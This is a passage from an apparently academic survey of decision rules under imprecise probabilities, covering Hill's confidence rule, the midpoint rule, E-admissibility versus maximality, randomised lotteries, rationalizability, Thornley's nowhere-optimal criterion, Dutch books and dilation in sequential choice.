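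Hill's rule is that the higher the stakes, the more confident an agent must be in a probability judgement before using it. He represents confidence by a nested family of model sets, in which each set contains all the smaller ones. The agent is very confident in a judgement if it holds on every model in a large set. For example, data on a reactor part might give a 95% confidence interval for its probability of failure of 0.0002 to 0.0005, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer can then be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002.

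A second element, which Hill calls the *cautiousness coefficient*, assigns one of the sets to each level of stakes. The agent then applies any rule for sets of models to the set that the stakes call for. In the version Hill studies most closely, the rule is Γ-maximin and the stakes of an action are its worst possible consequence. The score of action A is

the lowest value of EUₘ(A) for any model m in D(A),

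where D(A) is the set for A's stakes.

Hill illustrates the rule with an urn of one million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red. Treating dollars as utility, his two decisions become two bets:

| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest expected value, trusting the advisers | Lowest expected value, using only what is certain |
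|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large | +$10 million | −$1,000 million | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

Γ-maximin with a fixed set requires the governor to accept both bets or refuse both, because the large bet is the small one multiplied by 1,000. Hill's rule lets him trust his advisers about the small bet and accept it, but rely only on what he knows for certain about the large bet and refuse it.

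The smooth rule can give the same pair of answers. If the governor gives equal weight to a red chance of 1 in 100,000 and a red chance of 1 in 100, and uses the exponential φ with a = 0.001 per dollar, he accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. Hill's proof that the smooth rule cannot match his own rule also relies on the governor preferring to ignore his advisers completely whenever he could lose more than $10 million. A defender of the smooth rule may not want to copy that preference, because it makes a bet's value drop abruptly when the possible loss passes $10 million. The small bet is worth about $99,000 when multiplied by 9.9, but about −$1,000 when multiplied by 10.1. A family with many sets, instead of two, would make the change more gradual.

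Measuring stakes by the worst consequence also leaves out what the governor loses by refusing. If the advisers are right, he loses almost $10 million in expected value by refusing the large bet, a thousand times what he would lose by refusing the small one. The possible loss from accepting grows by the same factor, and only that loss makes the rule more cautious.

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) develops a version for agents who may be unable to rank two options. Their preferences are indeterminate only when they are less confident than the stakes require. Suppose the agent choosing among F, G and H is fairly confident that p is between 0.55 and 0.65, but very confident only that it is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the stakes are low, the agent can use the narrower set, on which F unanimously dominates G and H. If they are high, the agent must use the wider set, and maximality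 keeps all three actions.

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) argues that this approach compares well with other alternatives to Bayesianism. In his account, the nested sets represent beliefs and the cautiousness coefficient represents taste. This keeps beliefs and tastes separate, as Klibanoff and colleagues want, without requiring exact weights. He told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2017) that the approach suits the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which record both what is known and how uncertain it is. Hill (2022) also uses the nested sets to explain how people should revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts them.

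Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed *variational preferences*, a rule that gives each model a penalty for implausibility. The rule adds the penalty to an action's expected utility on each model and scores the action by the lowest total. A model with a large penalty rarely gives the lowest total, so it seldom affects the choice. Γ-maximin is the case where models in the set have no penalty and all others have an infinite one. If the penalty for p is 4 × (p − 0.5)², F's lowest total is 0.4375, at p = 0.375, and F beats H. With 2 in place of 4, F's lowest total is 0.375, at p = 0.25, and H wins. Hill, who covers the rule in his survey, doubts that the penalties represent belief alone, because a more cautious agent with the same evidence would have smaller ones.

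### The midpoint of the range

The *midpoint rule*, a proposal of 2026, uses neither weights nor a ranking of models. It scores an action by the point halfway between its lowest and highest expected utility, so F and G score 0.5 and H scores 0.4. This is Hurwicz's rule with α set to one half. The new part is a degree of preference. If A unanimously dominates B, the agent prefers A to degree 1. If neither dominates, the degree is

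(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

F is better than H to degree 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, while F and G are level.

The midpoint rule is meant to soften maximality's all-or-nothing verdicts. Suppose that the expected utility of a project, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −1 to 1,000,000. Maximality permits doing nothing, but forbids it if a little evidence raises the lower end from −1 to 1. Under the midpoint rule, the same evidence only raises the agent's degree of preference for the project from almost 1 to 1. Supporters suggest that an agent could use these degrees to decide how much to stake on an option or spend on finding out more.

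One argument for ranking actions by the midpoint of their range of expected utilities is that any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism. The midpoint also minimises the largest possible error, since no expected utility in the range is more than half the range's width away from it. For an event like E, with an interval of possible probabilities, the rule ranks actions the same way as a Bayesian who sets p at the middle of the interval. So someone who thinks it arbitrary to pick p = 0.5 should have the same worry about this rule.

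With more than two states, the midpoint rule can produce preferences that no Bayesian could have. Suppose an urn holds red, black and yellow balls in completely unknown proportions. A bet that pays 1 on red has a midpoint of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.4. But suppose the agent already owns a ticket that pays 1 on black. The bet on red plus the ticket pays between 0 and 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, while the sure 0.4 plus the ticket pays between 0.4 and 1.4, with a midpoint of 0.9. The preference reverses, although the ticket adds the same amount to both options in every state. A supporter can answer that the agent should compare its total prospects, which the ticket changes, but then the agent must know everything else it owns before comparing two simple bets.

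Outliers also remain a problem, because an extreme model gets half the weight in the score even though it can no longer rule out an action by itself. If the agent admits one more model, with p = 0.05, F's midpoint drops from 0.5 to 0.4, which only ties it with H.

Another criticism is that the degrees are themselves vague. Suppose an option's expected utility runs from about −100 to about 110, and the agent could defend moving either end up or down by 20. The midpoint might then be anywhere from −15 to 25, so the agent still can't tell whether the option is better than doing nothing. Supporters accept this but reply that such cases are fewer than under maximality. If the range runs from about −20 to about 110 with the same leeway, the midpoint is at least 25, while maximality still gives no verdict. The reply is right about that case, but it doesn't help an agent whose evidence gives no idea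 which end of the range is further from zero.

### Where the weights come from

Defenders of unweighted sets object that an agent who assigns precise weights claims knowledge it lacks. Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues for sets of probabilities in a series of essays on altruism, says that an agent who settles on one precise credence picks it over many others for no reason. Weighting all the models equally still leaves a choice, because the result depends on how the agent describes them. Equal weight on every value of p from 0.25 to 0.75 gives an average p of 0.5. Equal weight on every value of the odds on E, which run from 1/3 to 3, gives about 0.59, so the agent chooses F. Equal weight on every value of the odds *against* E gives about 0.41, so the agent chooses G.

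Bayesians answer that the edges of a set are no less arbitrary, and DiGiovanni agrees that the edges may be vague. Bayesians add that a single prior can represent ignorance about a coin quite well if it spreads its weight over the coin's possible biases. A defender of sets can reply that giving a rough range at least assumes less than giving an exact number. Moving the lower limit from 0.25 to 0.24 does not change the choice among F, G and H under maximality, whereas the different ways of being even-handed lead to opposite recommendations.

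The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of models. Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind a manager who knows something about each expert's credibility, or a forecaster whose past data favour some settings of a model over others. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth rule a new foundation for a similar case, in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. They start from preferences among ordinary actions and don't need separate bets on the models. In cases like these, a weight is a probability that some claim about the world is true, and Levi doesn't object to it when the agent has good grounds for the number. It is harder to say what a weight would measure when the models are just the probabilities a person might assign to a new government lasting its term. No amount of data on a single government would show that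 the true probability was 0.6 rather than 0.55.

Some defenders of sets go further and deny that the models in the set can differ in plausibility. They think an agent should drop any model that is less plausible than another and keep only models it cannot rank, which leaves no differences for Hill's nested sets or anyone's weights to represent. An agent who followed this rule would discard too much. One geologist's slightly better record isn't enough reason to ignore another geologist's estimate.

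An agent can also know the weights roughly. *a note against the maximality rule* points out that credences over the members of a set would turn it back into a precise probability. DiGiovanni's agent, who might put the probability that a pause in AI development reduces existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65, does not have to supply such credences. But rough limits on the weights narrow the set without reducing it to a single number. Suppose the agent choosing among F, G and H has two models, p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and can say only that each deserves at least 35% of the weight. The averaged p then lies between 0.425 and 0.575. F has a higher expected utility than H throughout that range, so even maximality eliminates H. An agent who cannot justify the 35% minimum has to keep the wider set, and maximality then does not eliminate H.

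## Third options and randomised choice

E-admissibility and maximality both permit H when the only alternative is F or the only alternative is G, but only maximality permits H when both are available. The dispute is over whether two alternatives can jointly rule out an action that neither can rule out alone.

### The expansion property

The consistency condition that Levi gives up is Sen's property γ (gamma), which requires an action permissible in each of several menus to stay permissible when the menus are combined. It is an *expansion property*, a condition on what happens when a menu grows. Maximality always satisfies it, because any rival that unanimously dominates H in the combined menu must already be on one of the smaller menus.

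A companion condition, property α, requires a permissible action to stay permissible when other actions are removed from the menu. Both rules satisfy it. Sen showed that a rule for finite menus satisfies both α and γ exactly when one fixed comparison between pairs of actions determines which actions it permits from every menu. A theorist who gives up γ but keeps α must therefore accept that pairwise comparisons don't determine what an agent may choose.

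This is a drawback of E-admissibility, because someone who is told not to take H can reasonably ask what to take instead. Whenever maximality eliminates an action from a finite menu, the agent can point to another that is better on every model. Under E-admissibility, the answer is F if p is high and G if p is low, which doesn't help an agent who doesn't know p. Property γ also lets people work through a long menu in parts. Engineers who have found a flood wall acceptable against each of ten alternatives don't have to compare it with all ten together.

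Keeping γ becomes harder to defend as H becomes worse. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an extreme case in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). An agent has one plausible model on which the probability of a proposition X is below 1%, and another on which it is above 99%. The agent can take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet unanimously dominates the sure option, because each saves less than one life in expectation on some model. But on every model, at least one of the two bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation.

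Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save just the one life. He asks the reader to suppose that only consequences matter, so no promise or personal right could make the sure option wrong. He concludes that the agent must be justified in preferring at least one of the bets to the sure option, even though each bet ranks below it on some plausible model.

The example makes the sure option look bad, but it doesn't show which bet the agent should prefer. A defender of maximality can point out that betting on X saves less than one life in expectation on a plausible model that the agent has no evidence against. The case for eliminating the sure option is stronger if a single available action is better whatever the probability of X.

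### A coin toss between the bets

Tossing a fair coin to choose between F and G is such an action. It is worth 0.5 on every model, so it unanimously dominates H. Once the toss is an available option, maximality eliminates H too, and both rules keep F, G and the toss. In Thornley's example, the same toss saves 50 lives in expectation on every model.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. A lottery that selects F with any chance between 30% and 70%, and otherwise G, beats H for every p from 0.25 to 0.75. However, the decision-maker must know the chances, and the lottery must be independent of E on every model. A coin that tended to select F when E was not going to happen would not help.

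The statistician Howard Raiffa used randomisation in 1961 to reply to Ellsberg. Someone can draw a ball from the urn of unknown composition and, without looking at it, toss a fair coin to decide whether to call red or black. Their chance of being right is then known to be one half, whatever mix of red and black balls the urn holds.

A lottery can also beat a sure payment when the problem isn't symmetric. In the coin problem where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, maximality keeps the sure payment of 2.35. Troffaes considers a lottery with a 20% chance of the tails bet and an 80% chance of the compromise. Its expected utility is 2.4 whatever the probability of heads, because the effects of changing that probability on the two bets cancel out. He suggests that the sure payment should perhaps not count as optimal.

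An E-admissible action is best on at least one of the plausible models. An average of its rivals can't beat it on that model, so no lottery over them can beat it on every model.

### When the two rules agree

The agreement over H is an instance of a general result that Walley proved. If the menu contains every lottery among its actions, and the model set is closed and convex, then an action is best on some model if and only if no action on the menu unanimously dominates it. A set is *closed* if it includes its boundary. The values of p from 0.25 to 0.75 form a closed set if they include both ends, but not if p must be strictly above 0.25.

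Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a proof that also covers some sets that are not closed. They show that if an action is best on no model in a convex set, some lottery among the E-admissible actions beats it on every model, provided that either

- the model set is closed, or
- the menu starts from finitely many actions and the model set is open, meaning that it includes none of its boundary.

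A graph shows how the proof works when there are two states. The horizontal axis is p and the vertical axis is expected utility, so each action is a straight line. F slopes up, G slopes down and H is flat at a height of 0.4. The points on or above both F's and G's lines form a convex, V-shaped region, whose lowest point is at p = 0.5 and a height of 0.5. The part of H's line over the plausible values of p is a segment, which is also convex. Since H is not best on any model, the segment does not touch the region.

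A straight line can then pass between the two, by the separating hyperplane theorem. If F's and G's lines are extended indefinitely in both directions, the dividing line must stay below the V along its whole length, so it can't be steeper than F or G. A lottery that selects F with chance t and G otherwise has a line with slope 2t − 1, so some lottery has the same slope as the dividing line. That lottery's line passes through the bottom of the V and therefore lies on or above the dividing line, which is above H at every plausible p. In this example, a flat line at 0.45 separates H from the V, and the lottery with zero slope is the fair coin. With more states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the lottery may involve more actions.

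The theorem depends on the set of probabilities being convex. Suppose the agent in the coin problem accepts only two probabilities of heads, 0.28 and 0.70, and can choose the heads bet, the tails bet, the compromise or any lottery among them. E-admissibility eliminates the compromise because it is best at neither probability. Maximality keeps it because no lottery beats it at both. A lottery between the two bets must select the heads bet with a chance below about 34% to beat the compromise at 0.28, and above about 94% to beat it at 0.70. Adding lotteries therefore doesn't reconcile the rules for someone who accepts two experts' probabilities but none in between.

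### Actions that are never a best response

In a game, the uncertain facts are what the other players will do, and a player's belief is a probability function over their possible choices. An action is a *best response* to a belief if it has the highest expected payoff on that belief. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) proved a closely related result for finite games. An action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed action has a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do.

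In terms of model sets, Pearce's lemma is the case where the player considers every belief plausible. The set of all beliefs is closed and convex, and unanimous dominance over it means a higher expected payoff against every combination of the others' choices. Walley's theorem also covers narrower sets, such as the beliefs of a player who is sure that an opponent will choose "left" at least a quarter of the time.

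Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Rationalizability*, include an example much like F, G and H. One player chooses among top, middle and bottom. Top gives 2 if the opponent goes left and −1 if the opponent goes right, bottom gives −1 and 2 respectively, and middle gives 0 either way. Middle does better than top only when the probability of left is below 1/3, and better than bottom only when it is above 2/3, so middle is never the best of the three. An even lottery between top and bottom has an expected payoff of 0.5 whichever way the opponent goes.

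With three or more players, the lemma holds only if players may treat their opponents' choices as correlated. Dean warns that otherwise some actions are never a best response even though no mixed action dominates them. This is again because the set of independent beliefs is not convex. A player might be certain that both opponents will go left, or certain that both will go right. Under either belief, the choices are independent, because learning one would add nothing about the other. Under an equal average of the two beliefs, each opponent's choice reveals the other's, so the average is not an independent belief.

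*Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* extends Pearce's result from finite sets of actions to compact ones, such as a closed range of prices.

Ruling out one action in a game can rule out others, because a player who knows that an opponent won't use it can discard beliefs that give it any probability. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the others' actions, which must themselves be best responses to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. Pearce and the economist Douglas Bernheim introduced the idea independently in 1984. *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Liu, 2013) replaces each player's single belief with a convex set of beliefs. An action is *E-rationalizable* if it survives when every player chooses by E-admissibility and expects the others to do the same.

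Liu's example is a game in which players cannot randomise. The row player chooses U, M or D, and the column player chooses L or R.

| Row player's action | Payoffs if the column player chooses L | Payoffs if the column player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| U | row 10, column 1 | row 0, column 2 |
| M | row 4, column 10 | row 4, column 1 |
| D | row 0, column 1 | row 10, column 2 |

The row player's payoffs from U, M and D are ten times those of F, H and G respectively. No belief makes M the best choice, so M is not E-rationalizable. Once the column player expects the row player to avoid M, R is the better choice against both U and D. The row player, expecting R, then picks D, so only D and R remain.

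If both players use Γ-maximin, all five actions survive. Suppose the row player thinks the chance of R is between 0.2 and 0.6. Then U and M have the same lowest expected payoff, 4, and the row player may choose M. If the column player rules out D and puts the chance of U between 0.45 and 0.95, L and R also tie, at 1.45. Each player's beliefs are then consistent with what the other may do. Maximality would also leave all five actions if neither player could randomise. The players can therefore work out what will happen if M is ruled out, but can't rule out any action if M survives.

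Liu proves that if players can randomise and their sets of beliefs are closed and convex, rationalizability, E-rationalizability and the Γ-maximin version all allow the same actions. He also proposes an interpretation in which the beliefs form a convex set even though nobody randomises. Each opponent might be drawn from a large population, and each model gives the proportion of that population that chooses each action. An agent with convex beliefs therefore can't necessarily choose a lottery over actions.

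### A missing model on the boundary

Even with every lottery on the menu, E-admissibility and maximality can disagree if the model set includes only part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues construct an example with three states, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. The model set contains every probability function with p₁ ≤ 1/3 and p₂ ≤ 2p₁, except those with p₁ ≤ 0.2 and p₂ = 2p₁. The exception removes part of one edge, but the set is still convex.

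| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| J | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

J is not the best option on any model. When p₁ is 0.2 or less, p₂ is less than twice p₁, so J is worth less than the sure payment. When p₁ is above 0.2, J is worth at most 0.2, and the bet on state 1 is worth more. E-admissibility therefore eliminates J.

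Maximality keeps J because no lottery between the other two actions beats it on every model. The sure payment alone doesn't beat J when the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, because the two tie. Any lottery that gives the bet on state 1 some chance is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is below 0.2, while J's value can be arbitrarily close to 0.2. For example, if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.71, a fair coin toss between the sure payment and the bet is worth 0.15 and J is worth 0.19.

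The relevant missing model has probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 (the paper misprints the second as 0.2). All three actions are worth 0.2 on this model, so adding it to the set makes J E-admissible. J is maximal with or without this model. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility can't be reduced to pairwise comparisons, even when lotteries are available, and that it can distinguish between sets of models that maximality cannot.

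The example shows this, but only because of the exact amount J pays in state 2. If J paid any less there, the sure payment would be better on every model and both rules would eliminate J. If J paid any more, it would be best on some model and both rules would keep it. The rules also disagree only if dominance means being better on every model, since the sure payment is never worse than J and is usually better. A stricter version of maximality could eliminate J for that reason, but it would do so even when the set includes the model on which the two tie and J is tied for best.

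An agent under Knightian uncertainty can rarely tell whether a probability of exactly 0.4 belongs in the set, so the example matters more for the theory than for practical choices. An infinite menu can cause the same problem even when the model set is open, if the best action approaches one that would be best only at the boundary, which the set excludes.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley calls an action *nowhere-optimal* if it doesn't maximise expected utility on any model, and *somewhere-uniquely-optimal* if it is the only action that does so on some model. He proposes that, when only the consequences matter, choosing a nowhere-optimal action is wrong and choosing a somewhere-uniquely-optimal action is permissible. This matches E-admissibility, except that it leaves open whether actions that only ever tie for best are permissible.

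Thornley offered the rule in reply to Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that people unaware of most of what might follow from their actions can't justify impartially preferring any action to another. Thornley accepts, for the sake of argument, that preferring one action to another requires it to be better on every model. Given the conditions of Pearce's lemma, for any nowhere-optimal action, some lottery is better on every model. Nothing can unanimously dominate a somewhere-uniquely-optimal action, because every alternative does worse on the model where that action is best. An agent can find such an action by maximising expected utility with the probabilities they would give if forced to, changing them slightly if there is a tie.

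Comparing H with the coin toss shows that H is a bad choice, but Thornley does not recommend the toss itself. A lottery's value on each model is an average of its options' values, so it is never the only best action on any model. The dominance argument gives his agent a reason to toss the coin instead of taking H, but no reason to take F instead of H. F is not better than H on every model, and the agent may take it only because nothing unanimously dominates it.

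Jesse Clifton, who helped judge the competition Thornley entered, doubts that being best on one model should count for much. Suppose an action is best on no model but strongly favoured by common-sense morality. The two alternatives are mediocre by common-sense morality, and each is best on one model but terrible on another. Clifton thinks the favoured action should at least be permissible. Thornley agrees that it may be, once the agent accounts for moral uncertainty, because his rule covers only the comparison of consequences. This limited scope makes the rule easier to accept but reduces its influence on the agent's final choice.

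### Whether the lottery must be available

One commenter on the essay objected that a lottery can rule out H only if the agent could choose that lottery. Adding every lottery to the menu makes the theorem work but doesn't show that the agent has those options. In large problems, the dominating lottery might spread probability over a huge number of actions, and the agent might have no way of finding it.

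Thornley replied with a case in which an agent is choosing between A and B, neither of which dominates the other. The agent remembers once finding a third option that dominated B but not A, and can't recall what it was. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to take B. The commenter shared the intuition and conceded that the original objection had been too strong, but was not sure that an unidentified option should count against a known one.

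The memory case supports the weaker claim that news of a dominating option is a reason to look for it. It gives less support to the claim that B is forbidden if the search fails, since the agent still has no reason to think A better than B. In the case of F, G and H, most people don't need to search, because they can toss a coin. The objection matters more when the agent can't identify the lottery or isn't free to use one. For example, a public official who has to justify a decision may not be able to say that it depended on a coin toss.

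### After the coin lands

Clifton also objects to requiring an agent to prefer the coin toss to H. Before the toss, the agent prefers it because it is better than H by 0.1 on every model. Once the coin lands, the agent has either F or G, and neither is better than H on every model. So the agent knows in advance that the preference will disappear however the coin lands. Clifton sees this as a kind of inconsistency over time and would like to repair the dominance rule, but says he has no repair to offer.

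The preference disappears because the toss is better than H for different reasons on different models. When p is below 0.4, the toss beats H only because it might select G. When p is above 0.6, the toss beats H only because it might select F. Either result therefore removes the advantage over H on some of the models. An agent with a single probability would still prefer at least one of the results to H, because on any one model a lottery between two actions can beat H only if at least one of the actions does.

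Thornley answers that anyone who rejects the preference for the toss must also reject one of the principles behind it, such as the principle that an agent may prefer whatever is better on every model. One possible repair suggested in the discussion is to enlarge the model set until the agent's present and later verdicts match. Another reply offers the counterexample of someone who has no preference between helping Amy and helping Bobby, but prefers tossing a coin to simply helping Bobby because the toss is fairer. This shows that preferring a lottery to each of its outcomes can be reasonable, but the reason is that the person values a fair procedure. The agent choosing between F and G cares only about the payoffs, and so has no comparable reason to prefer the coin toss.

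A lottery from the same discussion has a 90% chance of paying 0.39, a 5% chance of F and a 5% chance of G. It is worth 0.401 on every model, so it dominates H, although nine times out of ten the agent gets 0.39, which is worse than H on every model. With larger bets in place of F and G, the chance of the worse payment could be even closer to 1. Ordinary expected utility theory also approves of small likely losses in return for large unlikely gains, which makes this part of the result less troubling. The new difficulty is the one Clifton identified, that the agent may not prefer F or G to H when one of them comes up.

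An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting the stake. If half of a bet brings half the utility, then half of F together with half of G yields 0.5 whether or not E happens. A donor with Thornley's choice might likewise divide a budget between the two projects and save 50 lives in either case. Splitting the stake has the same expected utilities as the coin toss, but the agent continues to prefer it to H at least until learning whether E happened. When this option is available, maximality eliminates H without a lottery.

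*Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* gives a related result for games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. If each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own action, any action that is never a best response is worse than some other single action, whatever the opponents do. In the simplest case, going halfway between two actions is at least as good in every state as tossing a coin between them, so the agent can take the halfway action instead. When the choices are indivisible, as when a town has room for only one of two flood barriers, only a lottery can combine them, and Clifton's objection remains.

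### The flanking variants test

To use Thornley's rule, an agent has to recognise actions that are not best on any plausible model. He proposed comparing an action with *flanking variants*, which differ from it slightly in opposite directions. His example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for seriously ill children. He counts a model as plausible if an agent could settle on it by reflecting on the evidence already available. An agent seems unlikely to conclude from such reflection that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01, because something special would have to happen at exactly $5. Thornley concluded that the donation is nowhere-optimal.

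A commenter pointed out a gap in this reasoning. An action is nowhere-optimal only if, on each model, some alternative is strictly better. The test shows at most that $5 is never strictly better than both variants, and it could still tie with them. Suppose that within each model, every extra cent does the same amount of good or harm. If the agent can't tell whether an extra cent helps or harms, and the model set is convex, then the set contains a model on which the cent makes no difference. All three donations tie on that model, so $5 is E-admissible unless something else on the menu is better there.

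Thornley accepted the criticism. He had assumed that if an action is never uniquely best and is sometimes worse than an alternative, some lottery must be at least as good on every model and better on at least one. A sure payment of 0.5, offered alongside the bets F and G, is a counterexample. It ties with both bets when p is 0.5 and is worse than one of them at any other p, but no lottery between F and G meets that condition. He replaced the test with the question of whether reflection could make the action best or tied for best among all available actions. He still thinks the $5 donation fails, but says the new test is much harder to apply.

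Others worried that the original test would rule out almost every action, since any donation to any charity could be slightly larger or smaller. Thornley replied that extreme actions can pass, because someone who gives away all their money can't give more, but he acknowledged that even this donation could be made a millisecond earlier or later. Clifton doubts that people can tell which actions are best on at least one model, since real policies can vary in so many ways that a similar argument might cast doubt on any of them. On a finite menu, at least one action must be best or tied for best on each model, so a test that rules out every action must contain a mistake.

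## Choices made in sequence and the value of information

A rule that gives a sensible answer to each choice can still produce a bad series of choices, especially if the agent learns something between them. Γ-maximin can lead an agent to refuse free information. Maximality and E-admissibility are better in this respect, but they let an agent decline, one after the other, two bets that together guarantee a gain.

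### When a bookmaker can force a loss

A traditional argument for precise probabilities is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose betting odds don't fit a single probability function. For example, someone who pays 0.6 for a bet on F and 0.6 for a bet on G has spent 1.2 on bets that together return exactly 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

Schervish and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all protect an agent from Dutch books made up of *favourable* bets. A bet is favourable if, when the choice is between taking it and not betting, the rule permits only taking it. The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that some finite collection of favourable bets loses in every state.

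1. Choose any model in the set. The collection has a negative expected utility on that model, because an average of losses is a loss.
2. The collection's expected utility is the sum of the expected utilities of its bets, so at least one bet has a negative expected utility on that model.
3. Not betting is worth 0 on every model, so it is better than this bet on the chosen model. Γ-maximin therefore declines the bet, and maximality and E-admissibility both permit declining it.
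4. The bet is then not favourable under any of the three rules, which contradicts the supposition.

In the example with F, G and H, F and G are each favourable only at a price below 0.25. An agent who buys both at such prices spends less than 0.5 and receives 1.

Maximality and E-admissibility never require a sure loss, but without a further assumption they may allow one. At a price of 0.6, F and G each have a positive expected gain on some models and a negative one on others. If a bookmaker offers the two bets separately, these rules allow the agent to buy both and lose 0.2 for certain. Bewley's inertia assumption would prevent this, since an agent who starts with no bets would decline each one.

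### Refusing to look at a coin

The proof also doesn't cover information that arrives between choices. Seidenfeld devised an example that adds prices and a fair coin to the choice among F, G and H. The agent knows that the coin is unrelated to E. Before the toss, the agent can pay 0.40 for a mixed action that yields F if the coin lands heads and G if it lands tails. The mixed action is worth 0.5 on every model, for a net gain of 0.10.

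The agent can also wait until the coin has landed, then either buy F or G for 0.35 or take a sure 0.05, which is what H would be worth at the same price. The coin reveals nothing about E, so after either result F and G are each worth between −0.10 and 0.40. Under Γ-maximin, the agent takes the sure 0.05. An agent who foresees this buys the mixed action before the toss, because it is worth 0.10 and waiting is worth only 0.05.

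But an agent who waited could buy F after heads and G after tails. This would be the same mixed action for 0.35 instead of 0.40, and the agent would gain a net 0.15 on every model. The Γ-maximin agent in effect turns down a payment of 0.05 to look at the coin, and would turn down any payment below 0.10.

E-admissibility handles the example better. After the toss, it eliminates the sure 0.05, because on every model either F or G is worth at least 0.15. Before the toss, it eliminates the mixed action at 0.40, because on every model the agent can do better by waiting and then buying whichever bet is worth more on that model. But it does not guarantee the agent 0.15, because F and G are both E-admissible after the toss. The agent may therefore buy F whichever way the coin lands, which is worth −0.10 if p is 0.25.

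Γ-maximin's refusal depends on the agent trusting that the coin is fair. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) lets the chance of heads be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. The lowest expected utility of the mixed action then falls to 0.45, for a net gain of 0.05. This makes a Γ-maximin agent indifferent between buying the mixed action and waiting. With a slightly wider range, the agent would wait.

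### Choosing a plan or reasoning backwards

A *decision tree* is a diagram of such a problem that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or an uncertain event occurs. A *plan* says what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. In *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) distinguish three ways of using a rule in a tree. A *resolute* agent compares all the plans at the start, picks one and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent starts from the last choices, works out what it would do there and discards any plan it would not carry out. A *myopic* agent picks a plan without considering whether it will follow through.

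All three can use Γ-maximin in Seidenfeld's example, with different results:

| Agent | Before the toss | After the toss | Expected gain on every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Waits | Buys F after heads, G after tails | 0.15 |
| Sophisticated | Buys the mixed action | Has no choice left | 0.10 |
| Myopic | Waits, intending to buy F or G | Takes the sure payment | 0.05 |

The resolute agent does best, but it must violate its own rule. After heads, it buys F, whose lowest expected utility is −0.10, even though it could have 0.05 for certain. If Γ-maximin is the right way to choose at that point, the agent needs another reason to keep to the plan.

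Resolute choice is also hard to compute. Kikuti and colleagues' version of Seidenfeld's tree has twelve plans, because it includes H at 0.40 and a second mixed action with heads and tails reversed. A sophisticated Γ-maximin agent has to compare only four of them at the start. A tree with 20 later choices between two actions, all of which might arise, has more than a million plans. Kikuti and colleagues adopt backward reasoning partly because an agent with limited resources can't search every plan.

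Backward reasoning discards good plans under some rules but not others. Under Γ-maximin, it discards F and G after the toss, although together they make up the best plan. Under E-admissibility, as Kikuti and colleagues point out, an action that the rule eliminates at a later choice can't be part of an E-admissible plan for the whole tree. If a later action is not best on any model, the agent could improve the plan on each model by replacing that action. This assumes that the agent has some chance of reaching the later choice on every model.

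Maximality likewise discards nothing useful, but it can rule out too little. Before the coin lands, the plan to wait and then take 0.05 is worse on every model than buying the mixed action. After it lands, no available action beats taking 0.05 on every model, so maximality permits the agent to take it. An agent who applies maximality one choice at a time can therefore end up with the same result as the myopic Γ-maximin agent.

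### Evidence that widens a range

Seidenfeld's example is a case of *dilation*, in which evidence widens the range of an event's probability. Before the toss, the probability that the mixed action pays out is exactly 0.5 on every model. After heads, it pays out only if E happens, and after tails only if E does not. In both cases the probability then ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent knows before the toss that the range will widen however the coin lands.

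*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it. The probability of black is one half, because a shortage of black marbles in one urn offsets any excess in the other. If the agent learns which urn the marble came from, this offset no longer applies, and the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was.

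The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing which urn it is, the agent expects to gain 1 and takes the bet. Once the agent knows the urn, the bet's expected gain ranges from −1 to 3, so under Γ-maximin the agent declines it and gets nothing. A sophisticated Γ-maximin agent would therefore pay any price below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

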